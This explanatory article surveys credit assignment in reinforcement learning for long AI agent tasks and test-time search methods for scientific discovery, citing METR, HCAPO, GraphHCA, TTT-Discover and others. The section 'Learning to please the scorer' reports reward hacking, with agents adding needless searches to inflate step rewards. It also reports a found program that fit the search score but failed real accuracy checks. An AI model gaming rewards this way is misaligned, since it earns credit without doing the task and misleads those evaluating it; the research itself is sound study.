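Models have quickly become able to complete longer tasks, which we might not expect if a pass-or-fail reward teaches so little on them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

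METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to measure them. In March 2026, it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was not robust either, so nobody knows exactly how fast the time horizon has grown since the spring. But the increase from one hour to at least 16 is far too large for the correction to explain.

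This is strong evidence against the view that a single reward at the end of a long task prevents rapid progress. It is consistent with the calculation of information per token. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the task, a 16-hour task provides a sixteenth as much information per token as a one-hour task. Developers could have compensated for this with more computation, better base models or more informative rewards.

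A pass-or-fail result is also most informative on tasks as long as the model's time horizon, because the model succeeds at them half the time. A model that can do one-hour tasks half the time can learn from tasks of about that length. If this makes it better at two-hour tasks, it can learn from those next, much as a Go program's opponent becomes stronger at the same rate as the program. This is a plausible explanation for part of the increase, but METR's figures don't show whether developers trained their models this way.

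Developers have published little about how they achieved the longer horizons. Ord notes that they often keep training curves confidential and rarely say how much computation they spend on reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a detailed account of training but explains little about longer horizons, because DeepSeek had not yet applied reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale. Each attempt took too long to evaluate, and the model improved little on such tasks.

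Several explanations are therefore still conjecture. Better pre-training may have raised the initial pass rate on long tasks, developers may have rewarded partial success or single steps, and models may have used more computation for each task. A modest improvement in reliability could also have a large effect. If any error makes the whole task fail, as in the 20-step chain, going from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks would require the model to make errors about a sixteenth as often. Training could achieve this by making the model more reliable at steps it already knows.

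## Giving credit to single steps in long agent tasks

Developers who train models on long tasks can also reward single steps, and researchers have published many ways to do this. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 47 credit assignment methods for language models published between January 2024 and April 2026. A later version of the survey, which runs to the end of July, covers 69 papers, 40 of which deal at least partly with agents. An *agent* is a model that acts in rounds, for example by searching, opening a page or running a program, and reads each result before choosing its next action.

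The answer to a mathematics problem usually has between 500 and 30,000 tokens, according to Zhang, while an agent's attempt can have more than 100 rounds and up to a million tokens. A single score at the end therefore has to cover many more decisions.

### One decisive step out of ten

Suppose an agent has to report the temperature at which a certain enzyme works fastest. In ten steps, it searches a library, opens documents, takes notes and submits an answer. At step 4 it opens either the original paper or a later review that misprints the temperature. It always succeeds if it opens the paper and always fails if it opens the review. At each of the other nine steps it picks at random between two options, such as two wordings of a search, that lead to the same situation.

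Before training, the agent opens the paper with probability 0.2. Suppose it makes ten attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives every step of a successful attempt an advantage of (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = +2, and every step of a failed attempt −0.5. These advantages are right for step 4, but the other nine steps should get 0 because they made no difference. The errors on those nine steps cancel over many attempts but make each update noisier.

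### Process reward models

A *process reward model* is a separate model that scores each step. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They used it to choose among many solutions written by another model, and it picked a correct one for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a scorer trained only on final answers. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on the scores, so it could not adapt to them.

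DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 and reported several problems. General reasoning has no obvious division into steps. Automatic step labels were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps. A policy trained on a learned reward model also came to exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model took more computation. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. Dividing the work into steps is less of a problem for agents, because each action is a natural step.

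In the enzyme task, a scorer that marks steps as right or wrong would give all ten steps of a successful attempt the same top mark, since none is a mistake. It would not show that step 4 mattered most. In a failed attempt, it could locate the mistake only if someone who knew about the misprint had labeled its training data, because most experts would probably approve of opening a recent review.

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, doesn't need such experts. As Zhang describes it, a program completes a solution several times from each step and labels the step as correct if enough completions reach the right answer. No completion succeeds once the agent has opened the review, so this method would find the mistake even if nobody knew about the misprint. But it requires a final answer that a program can check.

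### Re-running from intermediate points

VinePPO uses such completions directly, without training a scorer. Kazemnejad and colleagues, who developed it, found that learned value functions did barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps. VinePPO uses the current policy to run K continuations from a point partway through an attempt, and takes their average reward as the value of that point. In the enzyme task, the average is about 0.2 at every point before step 4 and exactly 1 at every point after the agent has opened the paper, so step 4 gets a credit of about +0.8.

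With K = 10, the measured values before step 4 would be off by about 0.13 on average, so the first three steps would get small random credits. More continuations reduce this noise but require more computation. Ten continuations from the start of each of the ten steps take 10 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 550 steps, 55 times the length of the attempt. For a 100-step attempt, the factor is 505. OmegaPRM, another method in Zhang's survey, reduces the computation by divide and conquer. Repeatedly halving the range that contains the mistake would require about four starting points in the enzyme task instead of ten.

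Re-running also requires a copy of the situation. This is easy when the situation is only text, but an agent may have changed files or sent messages since then. Zhang treats a re-run from a properly restored situation as the most direct evidence of a step's effect. Comparisons of recorded attempts need further assumptions, and a model's estimate of what would have happened is mainly evidence about that model.

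In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) used re-runs to check a learned value function on two common tests for agents. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a description and buys it. The researchers tried several actions from the same point in a task, and after each action they continued the task to the end several times. They then checked whether the value function, trained with PPO, ranked the actions in the same order as the results of these runs.

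The rankings were less accurate for points further from the end, and close to chance for the most distant third. This pattern is consistent with the theoretical limit on crediting early steps from a final test, but training the value function on too little data could also cause it.

### Redistributing the final reward

RUDDER, a method from 2019, trains a network to predict an attempt's final return from the steps taken so far. Each step's reward is the change in this prediction. In the enzyme task, a perfect network would predict 0.2 until step 4 and then 1, so step 4 would get +0.8 and the others 0. Re-running gives the same credit but requires extra attempts.

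The network has to learn from recorded attempts what a re-run would measure directly, and it can easily learn coincidental patterns. Suppose the text of an attempt has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each present half the time. The chance that any given feature perfectly separates the two successes from the eight failures is 2 ÷ 2¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so we would expect about two such features, which more attempts would rule out.

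Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, also credits an action with the change in a predicted probability of success. It gives this credit less weight when the predictions have been poor. SCALE did better than the alternatives in most of their tests, by up to 4.1 percentage points.

### Working backwards from a success

Hindsight credit assignment is the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues that gave credit to the hot spring and none to the glass in the field-trip example. Let h(a | s) be the probability that the policy took action a in situation s, given that the attempt succeeded. One version of the method divides this by the policy's usual probability of the action:

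ρ = h(a | s) / π(a | s).

Every successful attempt opened the paper, so its ratio is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The ratio is 0 for the review and ½ ÷ ½ = 1 for each wording of a search. Multiplying each ratio by the average reward of 0.2 gives the expected reward after that action, which is 1 for the paper, 0 for the review and 0.2 for either wording.

An agent's action can be almost any text, so h is hard to estimate by counting. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a separate model for it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own language model instead. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

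1. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a final reward.
2. For each action, the program adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and computes the probability that the model now gives to the action it took. The model does not have to write any new text.
3. The program averages this probability over the tokens of the action and takes the fifth root, which makes the differences between actions smaller.
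4. It divides the result by the average over all actions in the same attempt, and limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.
5. It multiplies the final reward, discounted by 5% per step, by this ratio. It rescales the product within the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage. In successful attempts, it leaves out negative corrections.

The fourth step departs from the original definition by replacing π(a | s), which differs from action to action, with one average for the whole attempt. Suppose that each action in the enzyme task is a single token and that the model's hindsight is perfect, so it gives a probability of 1 to opening the paper and ½ to each wording. Their fifth roots are 1 and 0.87, and the average over the ten steps is 0.88. Opening the paper then gets a ratio of 1.13 and every other step gets 0.99, which is the right order but a far smaller difference than between the 5 and 1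 given by the original definition.

If each of the nine routine steps had only one sensible option, its probability in hindsight would also be 1. All ten ratios would then be 1, although the correct ratio for opening the paper would still be 5. HCAPO therefore favours actions that seem obvious once the outcome is known, which are not always the ones that changed it.

Tan and colleagues report a related problem in ALFWorld. The model scored cleaning the object as useful, but sometimes gave lower scores to the earlier steps of going to the right place and opening a container. Averaging each step's credit with the next step's raised the success rate of their larger model from 91.4% to 96.9%.

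### Estimating the same ratio from recorded attempts

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the extra pass through the model. By Bayes' rule, h(a | s) equals π(a | s) × P(success | s, a) ÷ P(success | s). If every action has a predictable effect and leads from situation s to situation s′, the ratio simplifies to

ρ = P(success | s′) / P(success | s).

This is again 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 for opening the paper. Hindsight credit, re-running and redistribution all depend on the chance of success before and after a step, and differ mainly in how they estimate it.

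GraphHCA merges identical situations from a group of attempts into one network and passes the final results backwards through it, discounting them slightly at each step to penalize detours. It then takes the logarithm of the ratio and compares the actions that different attempts took from the same situation. In the enzyme task, all ten attempts arrive at the same situation before step 4. The comparison gives opening the paper +2, opening the review −0.5 and every other step 0.

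GraphHCA adds these numbers to GRPO's advantages, so in a successful attempt step 4 gets +4 and the other steps still get +2. The undeserved credit remains, but is now half as large as the credit for the decisive step. The failed attempts contribute too, because they show what happens after the agent opens the review.

### Results against GRPO

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after training. Both studies used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and averaged their results over three random seeds.

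| Test and model size | GRPO in Tan and colleagues | HCAPO | GRPO in Zhu and colleagues | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 87.0 | 71.1 | 95.7 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 91.4 | 73.4 | 96.9 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 | 68.5 | 64.1 | 81.3 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 82.4 |

The gains on ALFWorld are large and similar for both model sizes. HCAPO's WebShop result is less certain, because Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from earlier papers, and Zhu and colleagues report 75.4% for GRPO with the 7B model, which is higher than HCAPO's 73.8%. On ALFWorld, HCAPO scored 91.4%, about the same as the 90.8% for GiGPO, an older method that compares actions taken from the same situation. The main improvement over GRPO may therefore come from crediting single steps in any reasonable way, rather than from using hindsight in particular.

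A comparison within HCAPO is more informative because it changes only the weight of the hindsight credit. When Tan and colleagues raised this weight from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 1, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 79.7% to 84.4% and then to 87.0%. Zhu and colleagues changed their own rule to judge each situation by its best recorded continuation instead of the average one. The success rate fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, perhaps because one lucky continuation can make a poor situation look good.

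GraphHCA computes credit in about 0.14 seconds per training update, compared with about 10 seconds for HCAPO. This saves little overall because producing the attempts and updating the model take about 209 seconds. GraphHCA saves more time by needing fewer updates than GRPO, reaching GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the training.

### Letting the agent cite its own key steps

Merging situations becomes difficult when an agent reads different documents in every attempt. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the summaries that the model already writes when the record of an attempt gets too long for it to process. Each summary replaces the record and must also cite the numbers of the steps that produced important evidence. Cited steps in successful attempts get extra credit.

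A model could cite everything, so the program compares the model's citations across attempts. The program treats two searches as the same step if they return mostly the same documents.

| Who cites the step | Effect on its credit |
|---|---|
| At least two successful attempts, no failed ones | A larger bonus in successful attempts |
| Both successful and failed attempts | No bonus |
| At least two failed attempts, no successful ones | A larger penalty in failed attempts |

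In the enzyme task, both successful attempts would probably cite opening the paper, so that step would earn the larger bonus. The failed attempts would probably cite the review, because the agent took its answer from there, so opening it would get the larger penalty. A search that every attempt cites would get no bonus.

The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, in which an agent answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Self-Credit answered 40.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.7% for GRPO and 32.1% for the best alternatives. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 33.3% and 41.4%. The test had only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead over the best alternatives is about seven questions for the smaller model and five for the larger one.

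The citations themselves seem to help. The smaller model answered 32.5% of the questions when Yin and colleagues applied the same comparison to randomly chosen steps, and 27.7% when they applied it to all steps.

### Learning to please the scorer

Rewards for single steps give a model more to learn from, but also more ways to earn reward without doing the task. Suppose a scorer gives 1 for every harmless step and 0 for opening the misprinted review. A failed attempt at the enzyme task then scores 9 out of 10. If the agent adds ten harmless searches, the failed attempt scores 19, while a successful attempt without them scores 10.

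Zhang explains that PURE, a method from 2025, reduces this problem by using the lowest score of any later step instead of the sum of their scores. Extra searches then gain nothing, because opening the review still scores 0. Rewarding changes in the probability of success also gives no credit for harmless extra steps, as long as the probabilities are right. If a network predicts the probabilities, an action that raises the prediction but not the real chance of success still earns credit, and a later step is penalized when the attempt fails.

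Yin and colleagues measured a case that looks like reward hacking. They removed the larger penalty for steps that only failed attempts cite, and kept the bonuses. The smaller model then searched excessively and did not settle on an answer. Its accuracy was 26.5% instead of 40.6%, slightly lower than with GRPO, which gives no credit to single steps. The larger model's accuracy was 34.9% instead of 47.0%.

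They think the smaller model probably over-optimised for the bonus, but they did not test this explanation separately. Only attempts with a right answer could earn a bonus, so a correct final reward was not enough to prevent the problem.

### From fifty steps to months of work

ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps and WebShop at most 15. On WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO needed about six steps per purchase, compared with about eight for GRPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents trained with Self-Credit took about 38 or 39 rounds. A three-month research project contains roughly 500 hours of work. If each agent step replaced one minute of that work, the project would take about 30,000 steps, or about 600 times the ALFWorld limit.

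The number of attempts is an even greater obstacle. Tan and colleagues used 19,200 attempts to train one model (150 updates with 128 attempts each). That is feasible in a household simulation, but not with three-month research projects. The attempts also have to come in groups that start from the same task, and GraphHCA requires them to pass through the same situations later on. In research, this kind of repetition occurs mainly in routine work, such as running a standard analysis on new data.

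Small models and short tests also make it hard to rank the methods. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which mixes credit for whole attempts with credit for single steps and gives the step credit more weight when the model's response was surprising. GACA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld with a 1.5B model, a higher score than GraphHCA's. But this was the best point of a single training run, reached after 275 updates. GACA had reached 92.2% after 150 updates, the length of training in the HCAPO and GraphHCA studies.

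The same paper contains better evidence for the general idea. When the researchers shuffled GACA's weights among the steps of each attempt, success fell from 96.9% to 88.5%. The weights themselves were unchanged, so the drop suggests that it matters which steps get them, although one training run cannot show how large the effect is.

Every method that works backwards from success also needs some successes. Before training, the 1.5B model completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks and the 7B model 14.8%. If these rates had been the same for every task, all eight attempts in a group would have failed 72% of the time for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. HCAPO multiplies the final reward by the ratio, so every step of a failed attempt gets zero. GraphHCA can learn from failed attempts only if others in the group succeed, because otherwise it estimates a success probability of zero for every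 situation.

Hindsight experience replay avoids this by giving a failed attempt a new goal, but in the enzyme task that would only teach the agent how to report a misprint. If all ten attempts opened the review, re-running would not help either, unless one of the continuations happened to open the paper. A person who knew about the misprint could still mark step 4 as wrong, but in original research there may be nobody who knows about the error.

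## Searching one open problem that has an automatic score

For some open problems, a computer can measure progress even though nobody knows the best answer. For example, it can time each new program for a calculation even when the fastest possible program is unknown. The search can then be rewarded for each small improvement, long before it breaks a record.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train a language model on the one problem they wanted it to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, is a form of *test-time training*, which means updating a model's weights while it works on the problem. They define a discovery as a solution that scores higher than the best one known.

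### Fifty rounds of attempts

One of their problems was TriMul, a calculation with matrices that the protein program AlphaFold performs. The model had to write a fast *kernel*, a small program that does the calculation on a graphics processor (GPU). The reward was proportional to 1 divided by the running time, or 0 if the kernel gave wrong results. TTT-Discover works as follows:

1. The program chooses eight earlier solutions from an archive. For TriMul, the archive starts with a slow but working kernel.
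2. The language model makes 64 attempts to improve each of them. An attempt consists of some reasoning and a complete new kernel.
3. A computer tests and times every kernel.
4. The program updates the model's weights to make the best attempts from each starting point more likely.
5. It adds some of the new kernels to the archive and returns to the first step.

After 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, it returns the fastest kernel it has found. The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and modify. A run cost about $500, or two cents per attempt.

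This archive, like Go-Explore's, lets the search continue from where an earlier attempt ended. If a record takes ten successive improvements, each receives its own reward, so the program never has to trace one final reward back through all ten.

### The best attempt instead of the average one

Reinforcement learning normally raises the average reward, which makes sense for a model that people will use many times. A search for a record score needs only one success, and nobody has to use the model afterwards.

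Suppose the record is 100 points. A cautious policy scores 99 every time, while a risky one scores 110 in 1% of attempts and 0 in the rest. The cautious policy averages 99 and the risky one averages 1.1, so training for the average favours the policy that never breaks the record. The risky policy has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.99^512) of breaking the record at least once in 512 attempts.

TTT-Discover replaces the average reward with

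J = log(average of e^(βR)),

where R is the reward of an attempt and β determines how much the highest rewards count. J/β is close to the average reward when β is near zero, and approaches the highest possible reward as β grows. For the cautious policy, J/β is always 99. For the risky policy, it is about 110 − 4.6/β unless β is very small, so the objective prefers the risky policy once β exceeds about 0.42.

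The gradient of J gives each attempt a weight of e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR). The attempt's advantage is this weight minus 1, with a penalty if the policy moves away from the original model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues struggled to find a single β that always worked. A high β made early updates unstable, while a low β made the advantages almost vanish later, when improvements were small.

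The program therefore sets β separately for each starting point. It raises β until the weights differ from equal weights by a fixed amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ln 2, which is the same as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. If one of 64 attempts beats the other 63, which all tie, it gets about 31% of the total weight, however small its lead. So a late improvement from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds can count as much as an early one from 10,000 to 5,000.

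### Choosing where to start

A search that always starts from the best solution can get stuck, like the robots in the maze. TTT-Discover instead gives every archived solution s a priority of

Q(s) + c × D × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

and starts from the solutions with the highest priority. Q(s) is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has earned, or the reward of s itself if there has been no such attempt. P(s) is larger for solutions with a higher rank, and D is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the archive. T counts all starting points used so far, n(s) counts how often the program has started from s or its descendants, and c is 1.

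Suppose the archive holds two solutions with rewards of 10 and 8. Then D is 2, and P is ⅔ for the better solution and ⅓ for the other. If the program has started from the better one 15 times without improvement, its priority is 10 + 2 × ⅔ × 4/16, or about 10.3. The untried solution has a priority of 8 + 2 × ⅓ × 4/1, or about 10.7, so the program starts from it next.

Earlier versions of this rule, including those in Go programs, used the average result from each starting point. TTT-Discover uses the best result, because the search needs only one great solution. But the rule does not measure how different two solutions are, so a stepping stone with a very low score may still go unselected for a long time.

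### Records in four fields

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried. The table gives most of their results next to the records they list.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
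| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an A100 GPU, in microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | None listed | 2,198 |
| TriMul on an H100 GPU, in microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | None listed | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder programming contest 58, in millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 848.41 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | None listed | 0.71 |

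It also matched the best known way to pack 26 or 32 circles into a square. On a second kernel problem, it did not beat the best human entry.

The margins differ greatly in importance. The Erdős problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that no difference between members of the two sets occurs too often. A suitable step function proves an upper limit on the problem's constant, and mathematicians have separately proved that the constant is above 0.379005. TTT-Discover lowered the upper limit by 0.000048, which closed about 2.5% of the gap between the two limits. No step function can raise the lower limit, so the score measures progress only on the upper one.

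The untrained model also beat the earlier Erdős record, reaching 0.380906 with 25,600 independent attempts. More than a third of the improvement therefore required neither training nor an archive. On TriMul, independent attempts produced kernels that were far too slow. A comparison on an H100 shows how much each part of the method added.

| Archive of earlier solutions | Weight updates | Fastest kernel, in microseconds |
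|---|---|---|
| No | None | 5,352 |
| No | TTT-Discover's objective | 5,274 |
| Yes | None | 2,061 |
| Yes | Average reward | 1,986 |
| Yes | TTT-Discover's objective | 1,203 |

Using the archive without training more than halved the running time, while training alone barely reduced it. Adding training to the archive helped only slightly when the objective was the average reward, but helped a great deal when it was the best result. Each figure comes from the best kernel in a single run, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

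A faster entry has since beaten the kernel record. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kernel took 1,262 microseconds when measured with different software. In the paper's August 2026 copy of the public ranking, the leading entry took 1,128 microseconds on the same set-up.

The competition's organisers said that TTT-Discover used a strategy similar to that of the best human-written kernels but executed it better. They also warned that storing numbers at lower precision, which the rules allowed, could cause errors in real use. Eric Sun, an MIT biologist who reviewed the noise-removal program, noted that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insights. The benchmark tests how well a program predicts hidden data, as a proxy for how well it recovers each gene's true activity.

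### Programs that evolve and theorems with easier variants

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, searched for mathematical constructions without changing a language model's weights. The model wrote programs, a computer scored them, and the best ones went into later prompts. AlphaEvolve extended this approach in 2025 with a more general coding system.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the language model then changes some of the better programs in a population, and the evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system also preserves variety by using separate populations or MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each type.

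These systems get their intermediate rewards from the evaluator, and designing a good evaluator can take a lot of expert work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many details of an experiment became clear only after the experts saw the first results. AlphaEvolve's users also suggested some mathematical methods, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they never intervened in TTT-Discover's optimisation.

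Outsiders can now build similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. The budgets in this comparison were not equal, though they were in the comparisons with two other open systems.

A proof checker gives only a pass or a fail, so proofs need a different source of intermediate rewards. For a hard theorem, AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write many easier variants, then trains on them by reinforcement learning before returning to the original. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Nature* published a description of AlphaProof in 2025.

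Suppose a model would prove the target theorem once in a million attempts. With 10,000 attempts, it has a 1% chance of earning any reward. If it instead makes ten attempts at each of 1,000 easier variants and succeeds 10% of the time, it earns about 1,000 rewards. Training on these rewards helps the model prove the target only if the variants require similar techniques. A theorem that depends on an entirely new concept may have no easier variant from which the model could learn that concept.

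### Training against a written memory

AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether weight updates are worthwhile. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore kept TTT-Discover's archive and scoring but replaced the weight updates with written notes, a method they call Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME).

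Every two rounds, the model reviews recent attempts and updates two sets of notes. One contains practical guidelines, such as a warning that a random-number function does not accept a particular setting. The other contains strategies from successful changes, such as averaging several directions of improvement when more than one point shares the maximum. All new attempts receive the guidelines, and half also receive a strategy adapted to their starting solution.

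The table compares the results for gpt-oss-120b.

| Problem | Archive only | Archive and training | Archive and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |

Both methods made 25,600 attempts per run. Writing and using the notes took additional model calls, but in tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, TTME still needed 83–85% less computation than training. It also scored higher than training on all three problems with that model. In a different search system, it scored higher on two other problems.

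This is good evidence that memory can match training on these problems, but weaker evidence that it is better. Liu and colleagues copied the training scores from the original papers instead of repeating those runs. They allowed each program 1,000 seconds, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a limit of 600. Liu and colleagues also give one score per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. The gaps between memory and training are much smaller than the gaps between training and the archive alone.

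A written rule can take effect after a single failure, while a weight update may need many examples to make the same mistake rare. Adding training to memory lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on both problems where Liu and colleagues tried it, although we might expect the two to complement each other.

### Training a small adviser

Two other methods from 2026 train one model to direct another, fixed model that writes the solutions. In Guidance-TTT (Jiang and colleagues), a small model describes a change to try, and a much stronger model turns the description into a program. The reward updates only the small model. This makes credit assignment somewhat easier, because the strong model is less likely to spoil a good idea with a programming mistake.

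The main test was to pack irregular shapes as tightly as possible, scored out of 100. Each version made 3,840 attempts. With Qwen3-8B as the adviser, the score was 91.89 with training and 84.85 without it. On TriMul, training reduced the running time only from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds.

When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write the packing programs by itself, the score was only 41.63. The other versions made the same number of attempts but also had help from the much stronger GLM-5.2, so this result is weak evidence about where to apply training. Showing the adviser a summary of a second earlier solution changed the scores about as much as training did, lowering the packing score to 82.12 but improving the TriMul time to 1,167 microseconds. Such large effects from a small change make it risky to rely on single runs.

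Jiang and colleagues also compared the costs of Guidance-TTT and TTT-Discover, using gpt-oss-120b to write the programs in both methods. Guidance-TTT cost about $120 and scored 83.19, while TTT-Discover cost about $283 and scored 83.72. TTT-Discover made almost seven times as many attempts.

*HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write a *harness*, which is the set of instructions, tools and settings that determines how another model works on a problem. One harness for circle packing included a tool that builds staggered arrangements. The reward for a harness is the fraction of the remaining gap to a published record that the other model closes when using it. Closing half of a tiny gap therefore gets the same reward as closing half of a large one, but the method needs a published result to aim for.

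With a 9-billion-parameter model in both roles, training the harness writer gave better results on 11 of 13 problems than only revising the harness from earlier feedback. The largest gain was on a matrix problem, where the score rose from 0.517 to 0.921. These were again single runs, and the same harness can lead to different solutions each time.

Ma and colleagues also compared three ways to use the reward on the Erdős problem and the second autocorrelation inequality. Each could use up to 320 *rollouts*, here meaning complete runs of either model. The table shows scores after 128 rollouts, scaled so that the best result in the comparison is 1.

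| What the reward changes | Erdős minimum overlap | Second autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the harness writer | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Only the text the harness writer reads | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Weights of the model that writes solutions | Below the plotted range | 0.26 |

The methods used the same number of rollouts, but the last one was a reduced version of TTT-Discover with 16 attempts per round instead of 512, so it had far fewer chances to find a rare good solution to learn from. The result supports training a harness writer when attempts are scarce, but it does not show that this would still be better with TTT-Discover's full budget.

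An advantage of a harness is that researchers can read it and use it with another model. Ma and colleagues tested the harnesses from the experiments with the 9-billion-parameter model on five other models, and each model's average score across 11 problems rose by 1.2 to 13.4 points.

In both studies, a trained adviser did better than an untrained one. But neither study compared training with notes as detailed as TTME's, so they don't show whether the weights have to change. On the mathematical problems, the evidence so far suggests that a search needs some way to use lessons from earlier attempts, and that a written memory can be enough.

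Ma and colleagues list an even smaller upper limit for the Erdős problem, 0.380859, from a system called Hyra. Improvements since the best human result have together closed only about 3.5% of the gap between that result and the proven lower limit.

### What the search needs from a problem

All these methods depend on quick, graded scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that TTT-Discover works only with continuous rewards, and that the most important direction for future work is problems whose rewards are sparse or pass-or-fail. Proving an unsolved conjecture is one such problem, since every failed proof scores 0.

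The speed of each test matters because each round depends on the results of the previous one. With enough computers, 50 rounds of ten-minute tests take a little over eight hours. A plant breeder who needs a full growing season to test a new variety would take 50 years to complete 50 rounds, even with 512 plots per round. Trials of drugs to prevent dementia have the same problem, since patients may take years to show a benefit.

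This kind of search also requires attempts that can be repeated many times without much money or time. A single-cell sequencing run costs thousands of dollars, and even at $1,000 each, 25,600 runs would cost $25.6 million. The noise-removal problem avoids this expense because every attempt reuses the same recorded data. An engineer designing a fusion reactor can test many ideas in simulation, but cannot build thousands of reactors to find out where the simulation is wrong. Astronomers may have to wait centuries for another nearby supernova.

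The goal must also stay fixed, and the score must represent it well. Jiang and colleagues searched for fast programs for the Lasso, a statistical method that selects useful variables. A program found with gpt-oss-120b did well enough in the search to be selected, but it failed the accuracy check on two of four real datasets not used in the search. The programs found with GLM-5.2 passed on all four. Extra tests can expose this kind of error when people agree on what a correct answer is.

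Exploratory research often starts without agreement on what to score. Ecologists surveying an unknown habitat must decide what matters there before they can rank their observations by a score. Mojica's early work on CRISPR also had no quantity to maximise, because it aimed to find out what the repeated DNA was for.

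## AI agents given open research questions

TTT-Discover and AlphaEvolve start from a problem with a score, but most research questions don't come with one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do without one. In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They did this for two papers.

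### Six days on an unpublished question

Both papers were under review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither was public, so the agents could not find the answers online or in their training data. The first was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The second was about detecting when new tables of data differ from the data a model was built for.

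Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to other agents. Each had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credit, and several AI reviewers that could comment on its drafts.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but clearly rejected both papers.

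| | Personas | Data detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' score | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Early exploration | Agent stopped after 5 of 42 planned hours | Agent dropped all six ideas within 14 hours |
| Share of the $3,000 used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Works cited (original paper) | 16 (52) | 36 (69) |

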